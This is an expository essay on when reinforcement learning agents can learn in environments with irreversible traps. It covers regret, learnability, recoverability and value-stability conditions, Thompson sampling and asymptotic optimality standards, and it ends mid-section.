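# When can an agent learn in environments with irreversible traps?

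## What a trap is, and what it means to learn a class of environments

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that start out ignorant of their environment and learn how to act in it by trial and error. After each action, the agent observes what happens and receives a numerical reward, and it aims to collect as much reward as it can. Many theorems in the field show that a given algorithm will eventually do nearly as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Most of these theorems assume that the agent can recover from any error. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), which models irreparable costs, says that "nearly all" work on sequential decisions makes this assumption, openly or tacitly. A trap is an action that causes a loss no later behaviour can make up for.

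The smallest example is a pair of environments, each with two buttons, A and B. In one environment, pressing A leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and pressing B leads to a reward of 0 at every step forever. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent can find out which environment it is in only by pressing a button, and after the first press its actions no longer affect its reward. Marcus Hutter described this pair in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, as the problem of heaven and hell, and later authors keep returning to it.

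No policy does well in both environments. Let μ₁ be the environment in which A is the good button, μ₂ the one in which B is, and p the probability that a given policy presses A. The agent has seen nothing yet, so p is the same in both environments. An agent that knew which button was good would collect T over T steps. In μ₁ the policy collects pT on average and falls short by (1 − p)T; in μ₂ it collects (1 − p)T and falls short by pT. The two shortfalls sum to T for every p, so at least one is T/2 or more. A policy that tosses a fair coin falls short by exactly T/2 in both, and no policy has a better worst case.

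Letting the agent wait does not help. Suppose a third action earns nothing and leaves the buttons as they were. Everything the agent sees before its first press is still the same in μ₁ and μ₂, so it presses the same button at the same time with the same probability in both. A press with s steps left earns s in exactly one of them. The rewards in the two environments therefore again sum to at most T, and the shortfalls to at least T. More buttons make the problem worse. With n buttons and n environments, each with a different good button, the agent falls short by at least (1 − 1/n)T in some environment.

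The same problem arises when the stakes are unequal. Suppose a wrong press loses the whole reward in μ₁ but only a hundredth of it in μ₂. The best compromise is to press A with probability 100/101, which still leaves a shortfall of about 0.0099T in each environment. Most people would simply press A and accept the possible loss of a hundredth of the reward to avoid losing all of it. In learning theory this still counts as a failure to learn, because the loss per step never shrinks. A theorem that a class of environments cannot be learned therefore doesn't, by itself, show whether the permanent loss is catastrophic or small.

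Permanence causes the damage here, since ignorance alone would lead to only a small loss. If each press gave a reward of 1 or 0 for that step only, and the agent could press again at the next step, it would try A and switch to B if A gave 0. It would lose at most 1 in either environment, however large T is.

### Environments, policies and regret

The general set-up in Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) allows for far more complicated worlds than a panel of buttons. At each step the agent picks an action from a finite set, then receives an observation, also from a finite set, and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any history and action. A policy π is a rule that picks the next action, possibly at random,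 based on the history.

This definition allows what happens next to depend on the entire history, so an action at step 3 may determine what happens at step 3,000. Many theorems require the environment to be a Markov decision process (MDP), a special case in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The two-button problem is an MDP with a starting state, a good state and a bad state.

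A policy and an environment together fix an expected total reward over T steps. Write this as Total(π, μ, T), and write Best(μ, T) for the largest total that any policy could expect in μ. The regret of π is the difference:

Reg(π, μ, T) = Best(μ, T) − Total(π, μ, T)

Regret lies between 0 and T, and how fast it grows is important. It is sublinear if Reg(π, μ, T)/T, the average loss per step, goes to zero as T grows. For example, an agent with a regret of √T has lost 1,000 after a million steps, an average of 0.001 per step, and this average keeps falling. If its regret is T/2 instead, the average stays at half a unit per step, so the regret is not sublinear.

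The comparison is harsh because Best(μ, T) belongs to an agent that knew μ before its first action. A fatal error at step 1 therefore counts against the learner again at every later step, even if the learner had no way to know the action was fatal.

A class is the set of environments that the agent treats as hypotheses, and we assume throughout that one of them is true. The standard goal is sublinear regret in every environment of the class. A weaker goal is good average performance over the class, weighted by how plausible each hypothesis is. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, argues for the stronger goal in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). In her account, learning which hypothesis is true means behaving optimally for that hypothesis, and a good average over many possible environments doesn't guarantee good performance in the one the agent is in. The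 two-button problem illustrates the drawback of the stronger goal.

### What counts as a trap

In the two-button problem anyone can point to the trap. A general definition needs a notion of the long run, and the usual way to get one is discounting. The agent now lives forever but gives a reward n steps ahead the weight γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, multiplies the sum by 1 − γ so that it lies between 0 and 1:

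U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) now plays the role of T. With γ = 0.99, 99% of the weight falls on the first 459 steps, so the agent gives almost no weight to step 1,000. We study the long run by letting γ approach 1. Regret is still the best attainable expectation minus the agent's own, and the counterpart of sublinear regret is regret that goes to zero as γ approaches 1. In the two-button problem, the regrets are 1 − p and p, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more at every value of γ.

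In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, let V(s, γ) be the most that an agent can expect from state s onward, and let Q(s, a, γ) be the most it can expect if it first takes action a. As γ approaches 1, these converge to limits V⁰(s) and Q⁰(s, a). Action a is a trap in state s if Q⁰(s, a) < V⁰(s), which means that even the best continuation after a loses a share of the long-run reward that does not vanish as the agent becomes more farsighted. Kosoy uses "trap" for the state that such an action leads to, but here it means the action itself. An action that is not a trap is safe. Every state has at least one safe action, because the best action is always safe.

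This definition uses expectations, so an action that destroys everything one time in ten and otherwise does no harm is a trap, because it loses a tenth of the long-run reward on average. The definition also ignores any disaster that no policy can avoid, which gives absurd results for an agent with a finite life. If the agent dies at step 1,000 whatever it does, and a dead agent earns nothing, then V⁰ is zero everywhere and no action is a trap, even one that kills the agent at step 2.

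Fixing the horizon or the discount factor γ at a realistic value removes the sharp line between traps and ordinary mistakes. Suppose that after a mistake the agent earns a reward of 0 for k steps, then returns to earning 1 per step. It loses a fraction 1 − γᵏ of the discounted reward it could have earned.

| Length of the shut-out | Share lost, γ = 0.99 | Share lost, γ = 0.9999 | Share lost, γ = 0.999999 |
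|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 63% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 steps | nearly 100% | 63% | 1% |
| Forever | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a fixed discount factor γ, "trap" can only mean an action that loses a substantial share of the value, and someone has to choose the threshold. At γ = 0.99, the agent has no practical reason to distinguish a setback of 10,000 steps from a permanent one, but at γ = 0.999999 the same setback is minor. In the limit as γ approaches 1, no threshold is needed. A survivable mistake in a finite MDP loses at most about (1 − γ) times a number that Kosoy derives from the environment (k in the table), so this loss shrinks to zero while the loss from a trap does not. Most of the theory therefore concerns the limit, and its results apply to an agent with a finite future only to the extent that this future is long compared with the time it takes to recover from a survivable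 mistake.

### Known horizons and endless futures

"The class is learnable" can mean two different things, and with traps about, the difference matters a good deal.

A class is learnable with a known horizon if for each T there is a policy, which may depend on T, such that regret is sublinear in every environment of the class. The designer knows how long the agent will run and may build a different agent for each length. The discounted version, which Kosoy usually uses, has one policy for each value of γ. A class is learnable by one policy if a single policy, fixed once and run forever, has sublinear regret in every environment of the class. Hutter calls such a policy self-optimizing in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) and observes that not every class has one. A self-optimizing policy can be used for every T, so learnability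 by one policy implies learnability with a known horizon, but the converse is false.

A policy that knows its horizon T can accept a small risk of entering a trap and reduce that risk as T grows. If it enters a trap with probability 1/√T, the expected loss is at most √T, which is sublinear. A single policy for all horizons can't adjust its risk to T. If it has a positive probability q of ever entering a trap in some environment, and the trap loses it a share c of the long-run reward, its regret there grows like qcT. To have sublinear regret, it must therefore avoid such traps forever with probability 1, while still learning everything it needs to know.

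When an agent can recover from its mistakes, an old trick turns a family of policies, each designed for a fixed number of steps, into a single policy. The agent runs the policy designed for 100 steps, then starts afresh with the one for 200, then 400, and so on. This relies on the environment being roughly as good after each restart as it was before. The trick fails if the agent falls into a trap, because restarting the policy doesn't reset the environment.

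The two senses of learnability can differ even when the agent knows the environment perfectly. Suppose an agent can save or spend. Saving earns nothing. If the agent spends after n steps of saving, it earns 1 at each of the next n steps and then 0 forever. With a known horizon of T steps, the best plan is to save for the first half and spend in the second, for a total of about T/2. Without a fixed horizon, the agent has no good time to start spending. If it spends after n steps, it earns n in total, and its regret grows like T/2 − n. If it never spends, it earns nothing, and its regret is T/2. Randomising the time does not help, because whenever the agent does spend, that time is early compared with a large enough T. The class containing only this environment is therefore learnable with a known horizon but not by one policy for all horizons. Spending is a trap by the long-run definition,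 although the agent must spend to earn anything.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward*, also by Hutter, has a similar example in which the best time to switch from one action to another is always the last step of the horizon. An immortal agent that follows the same reasoning never switches. Dynamic programming, the theory of optimal plans in known environments, has separate names for the two notions. In *Uniform value in Dynamic Programming* (2008), a problem has a limit value if the best average reward over T steps converges as T grows, and a uniform value if, in addition, one plan comes close to that limit over every sufficiently long horizon. *Asymptotic Properties of Optimal Trajectories in Dynamic Programming* (2010) confirms that some problems have a limit value but no uniform value.

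This complication does not arise in finite MDPs. Kosoy recalls the standard result that in any finite MDP, some actions remain optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, so an agent that knows which MDP it is in can use one policy for all of those discount factors. The result does not apply to the savings example, which has infinitely many states because the amount saved can grow without limit.

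### A deadly environment can belong to a learnable class

If the horizon is known, every class that contains only one environment is learnable, however deadly the environment is. For any environment μ and horizon T, some policy attains Best(μ, T), and the designer can use that policy when μ is the only member of the class. For example, suppose a corridor has a thousand doors in a row, each with ten handles, nine of them fatal. An agent that tries handles at random survives with probability one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But the class that contains only this corridor, with one particular sequence of safe handles, is learnable, because a policy with that sequence written into it has zero regret.

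Such an agent learns nothing in the ordinary sense of the word, because it has nothing left to find out. But the triviality is instructive. Each button environment on its own makes a learnable class, and the two together make an unlearnable one, although neither environment has changed in the least. So it makes no sense to ask of a single environment whether it is learnable. Only a class has that property, and a class loses it when its members disagree in the wrong way: the safe action under one hypothesis is a trap under another, and the agent has to choose before it has any evidence between them. (How one describes the uncertainty matters too: if a fair coin inside a single environment decides which button pays, the class has one member and every policy has zero regret.)

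Adding environments to an unlearnable class cannot make it learnable. A policy with low regret throughout a class also has low regret throughout every part of it, so if two environments cannot be learned together, no class that contains both is learnable. The class of all computable environments, meaning all those that a computer program could simulate, contains both button environments and is therefore unlearnable. This is a problem for a theory of general intelligence, because that class is the natural choice for an agent meant to cope with any environment. Leike concludes that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable. A class with only one environment is learnable, but only because the agent is assumed to know its environment already. Between these extremes are classes that contain traps and still leave the agent something to learn, and the question is which of them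 are learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an essay that compares the standard theory with a newer one for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only in part, finds that neither has a good model of what an agent should do where there may be traps, and calls this "a big open question".

Each of the main answers changes something in the two-button problem. The most common makes the bad button's effect reversible, so that a wrong press only loses some time; *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) precisely defines the difference between such a temporary loss and an irreversible one. Another answer keeps the buttons but relaxes the standard the agent must meet. Hutter suggested in 2000 counting the wrong press as one error instead of T lost rewards, because the agent had too little information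 to choose correctly. The drawback of this type of standard, as *AIXIjs* (2017) points out, is that every policy counts as optimal once the agent has fallen into a trap. A third answer assumes that the hypotheses share safe behaviour. For example, they might agree on which button is fatal and disagree only about things the agent can investigate without pressing it. The agent might also be able to detect the danger in advance. If the panel has a label that takes one step to read, the worst-case regret drops from T/2 to 1. Without a label, a mentor who knows the panel might press for the agent, as in the setting Kosoy analyses. The last answer gives up the demand for learnability. An agent that believes with probability 0.9 that A is the good button should press A, and if it is wrong, no theory could have guaranteed it a better result.

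## The view that every mistake must be recoverable

The standard way to handle traps is to assume there are none. This means that, under every hypothesis, an agent that has acted badly for a while can still earn the best long-run reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the most common approach in the theory but rejects it for high-stakes uses.

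This view has much in its favor. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) traces the failure in the two-button problem to the agent visiting the starting state only once, so it cannot use what it has learned. Assuming that every mistake is recoverable removes this obstacle. The assumption is also easy to work with because it can be checked separately for each environment, whereas learnability is a property of whole classes. Environments in which an agent can recover quickly do not conflict with one another as the two button environments do, and any countable collection of them (one that can be listed as first, second, third and so on) is learnable by a single policy.

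### Communicating MDPs and resets

In an MDP, the assumption usually takes the form that every state can be reached from every other, which makes the MDP communicating. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure how hard it is to get around by the diameter D: between any two states, some policy makes the journey in at most D steps on average. Their algorithm, UCRL2, is optimistic. It keeps track of all the MDPs that fit the data so far and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. With S states and A actions, its regret after T steps is at most of the order

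D · S · √(A · T)

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of √(D · S · A · T).

The diameter D appears in these bounds because a bad move may leave the agent D steps away from where it needs to be. With 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bound drops below T, and so becomes informative, after about 4 million steps. With a diameter of 10,000, this takes 40 billion steps. If the environment has a trap, D is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee, however long the agent runs.

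The diameter does not have to be finite, because the agent does not need a way back to bad states. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) gives an example with two states. The second gives a reward of 1 at every step and has no exit. The first gives a slightly smaller reward, 1 − α, and has an action that leads to the second with probability ε. The diameter is infinite, but an optimal agent has no reason to return to the first state. *REGAL* therefore replaces D with the span, which is how much more total reward an optimal agent gets if it starts in the best state instead of the worst. In the example the span is α/ε. The results cover weakly communicating MDPs, in which some states are all reachable from each other and the agent eventually leaves the rest for good under every policy. They do not extend to general MDPs, because there the agent may end up in a state with no path to the best rewards.

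Weak communication also makes the two senses of learnability equivalent. Wang and Si use the restart trick to turn policies for known horizons into a single policy with sublinear regret. The trick, which would fail if there were traps, works here because the best long-run average reward is the same from every state, so every restart begins with the same long-run prospects.

The other common form of the assumption is a periodic reset. The agent acts for H steps, then something external returns it to a starting state, and this happens K times. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this episodic setting the most extensively studied in online reinforcement learning. Regret is now the gap between the best attainable reward in an episode and the agent's own, summed over the K episodes. Resets make the two-button problem trivial. The agent loses at most H in the first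 episode and presses the right button in all the others, so its average loss per episode is at most H/K.

Some results still depend on these assumptions, even though they appear to go beyond them. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) points out that designers often list states that can never occur. In the video game Breakout, for example, a wall with a hole in its middle is a valid picture, but play that starts from a solid wall can't produce it. UCRL2 assigns optimistically high rewards to such states, keeps trying to reach them and suffers linear regret. The paper fixes this with an algorithm whose regret grows roughly like √T, but it assumes that the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach. Resets ensure this, but the two-button problem violates it. An agent can safely stop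 looking for unreachable states, but doing so doesn't protect it from traps it can reach.

### Recoverable and value-stable environments

Everything so far depends on states, but a general environment may have none that the agent can recognise. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter drop states and require only that the agent be able to recover its reward.

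They measure success by the long-run average reward. This average may never settle down, so they distinguish its upper limit, the highest level that it comes arbitrarily close to again and again, from its lower limit. Let V̄*(ν) be the best upper limit that any policy attains in environment ν. Then ν is recoverable if, after every history z that can occur in it, some policy still attains this value with certainty:

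P( upper limit of (r₁ + … + r_m)/m equals V̄*(ν) | z ) = 1

This definition puts no bound on how long recovery takes. Value-stability adds one. Let r*₁, r*₂, … be the expected rewards of an agent that has acted optimally in ν from the start, so that their average converges to the best value V*(ν). Now take an agent that has done anything at all up to step k and then finds out that ν is the true environment. The environment is value-stable if this latecomer has a policy, with rewards r₍k₎, r₍k+1₎, …, such that for every n and every ε > 0:

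P( (r*₍k₎ + … + r*₍k+n₎) − (r₍k₎ + … + r₍k+n₎) > d(k, ε) + nε | z ) ≤ φ(n, ε)

Here d(k, ε) is the fixed amount of reward the agent can lose because of its first k steps, and it must grow more slowly than k. The term nε allows for a further small loss per step, and φ(n, ε) bounds the probability of a larger total loss. The sum of φ(n, ε) over all n must be finite, and the same φ must work for every history. Suppose the agent starts after a million bad steps. If d(k, ε) is √k, it can lose about 1,000 units of later reward because of them, or 0.001 per step over the next million steps. If d(k, ε) is k, it can lose a million units, or 1 per step over the same period.

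Every finite MDP in which some policy visits every state infinitely often is value-stable. To show that the definition covers more than this, Ryabko and Hutter describe a slot machine with infinitely many arms, numbered from 0. Each arm pays 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise pays 0. The agent starts at arm 0 and can pull the current arm, move up one arm or move down. Moves pay nothing.

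Suppose that moving down always takes the agent straight back to arm 0. An optimal agent can climb to better arms slowly, reaching no higher than arm √t by step t. An agent that starts this climb late, at step k, can then go back to the bottom and catch up in about √k moves, so the environment is value-stable. Now suppose that moving down takes the agent down only one arm, that arm 0 always gives a reward of 1, and that the other arms give none. An agent that has climbed n arms needs n moves to return. It can always do this, and its average reward then gradually rises back towards 1, so the environment is recoverable. But after wasting n steps going up, the agent loses another n coming down, and no d(k, ε) that grows more slowly than k can bound this loss, so the environment is not value-stable.

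### What each property guarantees

By Theorem 3 of the paper, every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy, meaning one whose long-run average reward is optimal in each of them. Theorem 4 guarantees much less for recoverable environments, only that every countable class of them has a policy that attains the best upper limit of the average reward.

The upper limit of an agent's average reward can be high even if the average repeatedly falls very low. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step of one block and 0 at every step of the next, and each block is ten times as long as everything before it. The average is at least 0.9 after a good block and below 0.1 after a bad one. If the blocks grow faster still, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit is 0. Theorem 4 permits this because of how the policy in its proof works. The policy goes through the list of hypotheses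 so that each comes up infinitely often. It acts optimally for each one until its average is close to the value the hypothesis predicts, or until the evidence against the hypothesis is strong enough. The agent always recovers when the true environment comes up, however much damage it did in between, but nothing limits how low its average sinks while it is acting on false hypotheses.

The policy behind Theorem 3 has to explore without letting its average reward fall. The proof is easiest to follow in deterministic environments, where a single wrong prediction refutes a hypothesis. Suppose the first three hypotheses on the list have best average rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, and the third is true.

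The agent takes the first hypothesis that fits the history and acts optimally for it until its average is within a small ε of 0.5. Then it looks for the first hypothesis with a higher value, which is the second, and acts optimally for that. If its average does not approach 0.8, the second hypothesis is false. This inference depends on the agent being able to recover from its earlier actions. Otherwise, the second hypothesis might be true, and those actions might have put 0.8 out of reach.

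The agent next tests the third hypothesis, and its average does approach 0.6. This does not yet refute the first hypothesis, because a lucky stretch might occur even if the best long-run average is 0.5. So the agent returns to the first hypothesis until its average is within a smaller ε of 0.5, then goes back to the third. It cannot alternate forever while both hypotheses fit the history, because if the first were true, no policy could bring the average close to 0.6 infinitely often. After finitely many rounds, the first hypothesis no longer fits the history, and the third becomes the working hypothesis.

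The agent never learns that it has found the truth, so it keeps testing hypotheses that promise more reward. Value-stability limits how much reward each test can lose. In the full proof, a test that begins at step k ends by step 3k, or earlier if the agent's reward falls too far below what the tested hypothesis predicts. The permitted shortfall is d(k, ε), which grows more slowly than k, plus a small loss per step. After the test, the agent catches up under the true hypothesis, and the reward it loses in doing so also grows more slowly than k. If these losses could grow in proportion to k, each test might lower the average reward by a fixed amount, and Ryabko and Hutter prove in Proposition 11 that the theorem then fails for some countable classes.

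In random environments, a single observation can rarely refute a hypothesis. The agent instead divides the probability that the hypothesis gave to the history by the probability that a weighted mixture of all the hypotheses gave to it. This ratio stays above some positive number for the true environment and goes to zero for any hypothesis that the tests have shown to be false. The agent drops hypotheses whose ratio falls below a threshold, and it lowers the threshold over time so that bad luck cannot permanently exclude the true environment.

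### Thompson sampling and the effect of discounting

This policy was constructed for a proof, but Thompson sampling, a more natural learner, meets a similar standard. This method from the 1930s picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, then updates the probabilities and picks again. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves that the method's regret is sublinear in every environment in a countable class that satisfies the paper's version of recoverability.

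Their agent discounts the future and follows each sampled hypothesis for one effective horizon, the number of steps that carry all but a small share ε of the remaining discount weight. Let V*(h) be the best discounted value attainable after history h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one agent follows the optimal policy for t − 1 steps and another follows the worst possible policy for the same number of steps. The condition requires that the difference between the two agents' expected V*(h) goes to zero as t grows.

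The proof relies on Thompson sampling being asymptotically optimal, meaning that, on average, it eventually does almost as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. Recoverability ensures that this position is almost as good as any other. Leike and colleagues then convert discounted rewards into an undiscounted total, which requires the discount weights to stay positive, never increase and have an effective horizon that grows more slowly than t.

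Ordinary geometric discounting, with weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, satisfies these requirements but makes the recoverability condition very demanding. With γ = 0.99, a mistake that deprives the agent of all reward for 100 steps reduces its value by 63%, whether it happens at step 1,000 or step 1,000,000. The difference between the two agents never shrinks, so the condition fails, even though a 100-step setback is trivial in the long run. To satisfy the condition, the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery as time passed.

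The solution is to make the agent more patient over time. Leike and colleagues mention the weights e^(−√t)/√t, whose effective horizon grows roughly like √t. Under these weights, the same 100-step setback reduces the value by about 5% at step one million and by about 0.05% at step ten billion. Every weakly communicating MDP with finitely many states then satisfies the condition, even if the agent observes the states only partially.

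The 2016 recoverability condition is closer to value-stability than to Ryabko and Hutter's 2008 recoverability. In the slot machine where the agent can move down only one arm at a time, the worst policy climbs for t − 1 steps, and returning takes as many steps. From there, an agent that looks only about √t steps ahead sees no reward. The environment is recoverable in the 2008 sense but fails the 2016 condition, which also limits how long recovery may take.

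Leike and colleagues note that without recoverability, an agent that maximises discounted reward can have linear regret even if it knows its environment, because it may accept a permanent loss later in exchange for a gain now.

### Recovery is sufficient but not necessary

By these theorems, quick recovery is enough for learning a countable class. But an agent can also learn without it, as in the corridor of fatal door handles, and assuming it excludes many learnable classes along with the unlearnable ones.

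Ryabko and Hutter prove a subtler version of this in their Claim 13, which states that some countable classes of environments have self-optimizing policies even though the environments are not value-stable. In their example, the agent has two actions, a and b. Action a always gives reward 1. Action b gives no reward until the agent has taken a at least s times and has taken b more times in a row than it has taken a in total. From then on, b gives reward 2. The class contains one such environment for each s = 1, 2, 3, and so on. None is value-stable, because an agent that has taken a for k steps must then take b about k times without reward. Yet the class is easy to learn. The agent proceeds in rounds, taking a once and then b twice in the first, a once and then b three times in the second, and so on. By round s it has met both conditions, and it then takes b forever.

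The slot machine shows the same thing in a setting closer to real exploration. Suppose the agent can move down only one arm at a time. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 half the time, and at most one other arm, at an unknown height, always gives 1, while the rest never do. No environment in this class is value-stable. But the agent can climb to arm 1 at step 1, arm 2 at step 8, arm 3 at step 27 and so on, trying each arm once and coming back down if it gives no reward. These trips take only about T^(2/3) of the first T steps. Value-stability requires that the agent can recover with little lost reward from every possible past, including pasts that no sensible learner would create, so a learner that chooses when and how far to explore needs much less.

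Ryabko and Hutter left open whether there is a meaningful condition that is both necessary and sufficient for learning, and the question still appears to be open. The nearest answers concern bandits, where the agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms and a pull has no effect on later rewards. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (2024) shows that these are learnable exactly when a certain number, computed from the class of possible reward functions, is positive at every level of accuracy. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (2026) extends this to rewards that an adversary fixes in advance, with the number computed from a larger class that also includes mixtures of the reward functions. Neither result covers traps, since these bandits have none. For MDPs, Wang and Si give weak communication only as a sufficient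 condition.

The absence of traps does not always make learning possible. Suppose an agent predicts a sequence of zeros and ones and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess. Its guesses don't affect the sequence, so once it learns the truth it can start earning the full reward at once, whatever it did before. All these environments are therefore value-stable. But if every infinite sequence is a hypothesis, then for any deterministic policy there is a sequence that makes every one of its guesses wrong. This class is uncountable, so Theorem 3 does not apply to it. Some uncountable classes are learnable, such as the finite MDPs in which some policy keeps visiting every state. Ryabko and Hutter say that finding a condition to replace countability is perhaps the main open problem.

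### Whether real mistakes are recoverable

Recent work gives some reason to doubt that every mistake is recoverable, since even a mistake that doesn't look disastrous can cause a permanent loss. *Influential Bandits* (Sato and Ito, 2025) studies bandits in which each pull changes the later losses of all the arms, as when one advertisement makes viewers tired of similar ones. In a two-armed example, the best plan is to pull the second arm every time, for a total loss of T²/8 over T pulls. If the agent starts by pulling the first arm once, every later pull of the second adds 1/4 more to the loss. Even with perfect play from then on, the agent's regret is T/4 + 1/8. Because the agent cannot know in advance which arm is which, no algorithm avoids linear regret both in this problem and in the version with the arms swapped.

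This counterexample is weaker than it looks. Losses in this model can grow without limit, and the extra T/4 becomes a negligible share of the total T²/8 as T grows. If we rescaled the losses to lie between 0 and 1, as in most of the theory, the first mistake would add only a constant amount to the total loss and would not count as a trap. Sato and Ito call sublinear regret an unrealistic goal here and aim for regret that grows more slowly than T². Their algorithm's regret is on the order of T log T for a fixed number of arms. So an effect can be irreversible without making the environment unlearnable in the sense that matters here.

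Robotics provides harder cases. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) trained simulated robots on tasks where they could vary how easy it was to make an irreversible mistake. In one task, a robot arm moved objects around a table, and any object that fell off was out of reach for good. As the goals moved closer to the edge, the share of test runs in which the object was lost rose from 10% to 95% for agents that learned without resets, but stayed at zero for agents with resets. When the researchers added a shelf within reach just below the edge, objects left the table as often as before, but none was lost for good. The failures were therefore due to the permanence of the falls rather than the difficulty of the task.

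In a navigation task, methods designed for learning without resets also ended up trapped in nearly every run at the hardest setting. One method that plans with a learned model of the world fell into the trap while exploring, but its final policy crossed the danger zone safely. Shaik and Venkataraman explain these failures by the way risk accumulates. If each step carries a risk of at least ε of permanent failure, the chance of surviving t steps is at most (1 − ε)^t. With a risk of one in 10,000 per step, an agent has about one chance in 22,000 of surviving 100,000 steps.

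A defender of the assumption can reply that the same experiments show how well resets work, so agents should learn in simulators and laboratories, where resets are easy. This is sound advice for many machines. Plaut and colleagues object that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations after deployment that its training did not cover, and will have to learn from them without resets. For example, a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

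## The view that an agent should be judged from where it stands

The second answer to the problem of traps judges an agent only on what it does from its current situation onward. The environments still have traps, but we compare the agent with the best policy that starts from the same history, with the same damage already done, rather than with an agent that knew the environment from the first step. A car that has crashed, for example, can still act well by stopping at the roadside or badly by rolling on into traffic.

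Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, gave this idea two precise forms. Let hₜ be the history before step t, γₖ the weight the agent puts on the reward at step k, and Γₜ the sum of all weights from step t on. The value of policy π in environment μ after hₜ is the expectation, given hₜ, of

(γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …) / Γₜ

Write V(π, μ, hₜ) for this value and V*(μ, hₜ) for the largest value that any policy has from the same history. The agent's gap at step t is

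Gap(t) = V*(μ, hₜ) − V(π, μ, hₜ)

The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class and with probability 1, Gap(t) → 0 as t grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap goes to zero instead:

(Gap(1) + Gap(2) + … + Gap(n)) / n → 0

An agent that meets only the weak standard may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up shrinks to zero. Under both standards, hₜ appears in both terms of the gap, so anything the agent has already lost lowers both and cancels out.

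In the two-button problem, the gap is zero from the second step on, because no policy can change its reward after the first press. Every policy is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal. If the agent can also wait, a policy must eventually press a button to be strongly asymptotically optimal, but it can press either one.

### Exploring forever at a vanishing cost

The standard is far from trivial in other environments. Leike gives an example in which one action always gives a small reward. The other starts a long path that gives no reward at first but, from some unknown step onward, ends in the maximal reward. If the agent last tried the whole path at step 1,000, it can't tell whether the path started leading to the maximal reward at step 1,001. It therefore has to keep trying the path, for a full effective horizon each time.

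Lattimore and Hutter's Theorem 11 shows that an agent can explore this much and still be weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments with geometric discounting. The agent lists the hypotheses and normally follows the optimal policy for the first one that fits everything it has seen. At each step n, with probability 1/n, it also starts a burst of exploration lasting about log n steps, in which it picks actions by tossing a coin.

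The first step of the proof is to show that the agent changes its working hypothesis only finitely often. The agent never returns to a hypothesis that has made a wrong prediction, and it never moves past the true one. So it settles on some hypothesis ν, which need not be true.

Suppose the average shortfall of the ν-optimal policy from the truly optimal one does not vanish. Then the policy falls short so often that bursts begin at infinitely many of the steps where it does. At each such step, ν makes a false prediction within the effective horizon about either the ν-optimal plan or the better one, since otherwise the better plan would be ν-optimal. With two actions and a horizon of h steps, coin flips select any given plan with probability 1/2ʰ. This probability is the same for every long enough burst, so over infinitely many bursts the agent is certain to carry out a plan that refutes ν.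 But the agent settled on ν, so nothing ever refutes it. The average shortfall must therefore vanish.

The bursts take up little time. In the first million steps the agent can expect about 14 of them, lasting about 100 steps in total. Each burst also lowers the agent's value for about one effective horizon before it starts. The average gap still goes to zero, but the policy misses the strong standard because the gap at the start of each burst does not.

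Nobody could use this policy. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Coin flips would reproduce a given plan of that length about once in 10¹³⁸ attempts, and with natural logarithms, bursts only become that long around step 10¹⁹⁹. No computer program can find the first hypothesis that fits the history either, because no program can list all the computable environments and nothing else.

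### Thompson sampling and the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner

Thompson sampling explores more selectively, since it only tries plans that are optimal under some hypothesis it has not ruled out. Leike and colleagues prove that it is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments, including random ones. This means that the expected value of Gap(t) goes to zero or, equivalently, that for any ε > 0 the probability that the gap exceeds ε goes to zero. Asymptotic optimality in mean neither implies weak asymptotic optimality nor follows from it. The 2016 paper left open whether Thompson sampling is also weakly asymptotically optimal, although later papers list it as weakly optimal.

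The proof starts from the general fact that, as a Bayesian agent gathers evidence, the hypotheses that keep substantial probability come to agree about what it will observe under its own behaviour. They might still disagree about what would happen under plans it does not follow. But if a hypothesis ρ has probability w, the agent draws it for two periods in a row with probability about w². When this happens, the agent follows the ρ-optimal policy for a whole horizon from any step in the first period. A disagreement of size d about that policy would therefore mean a disagreement of at least w²d about the agent's own behaviour. Since the disagreement about its own behaviour goes to zero, d does too.

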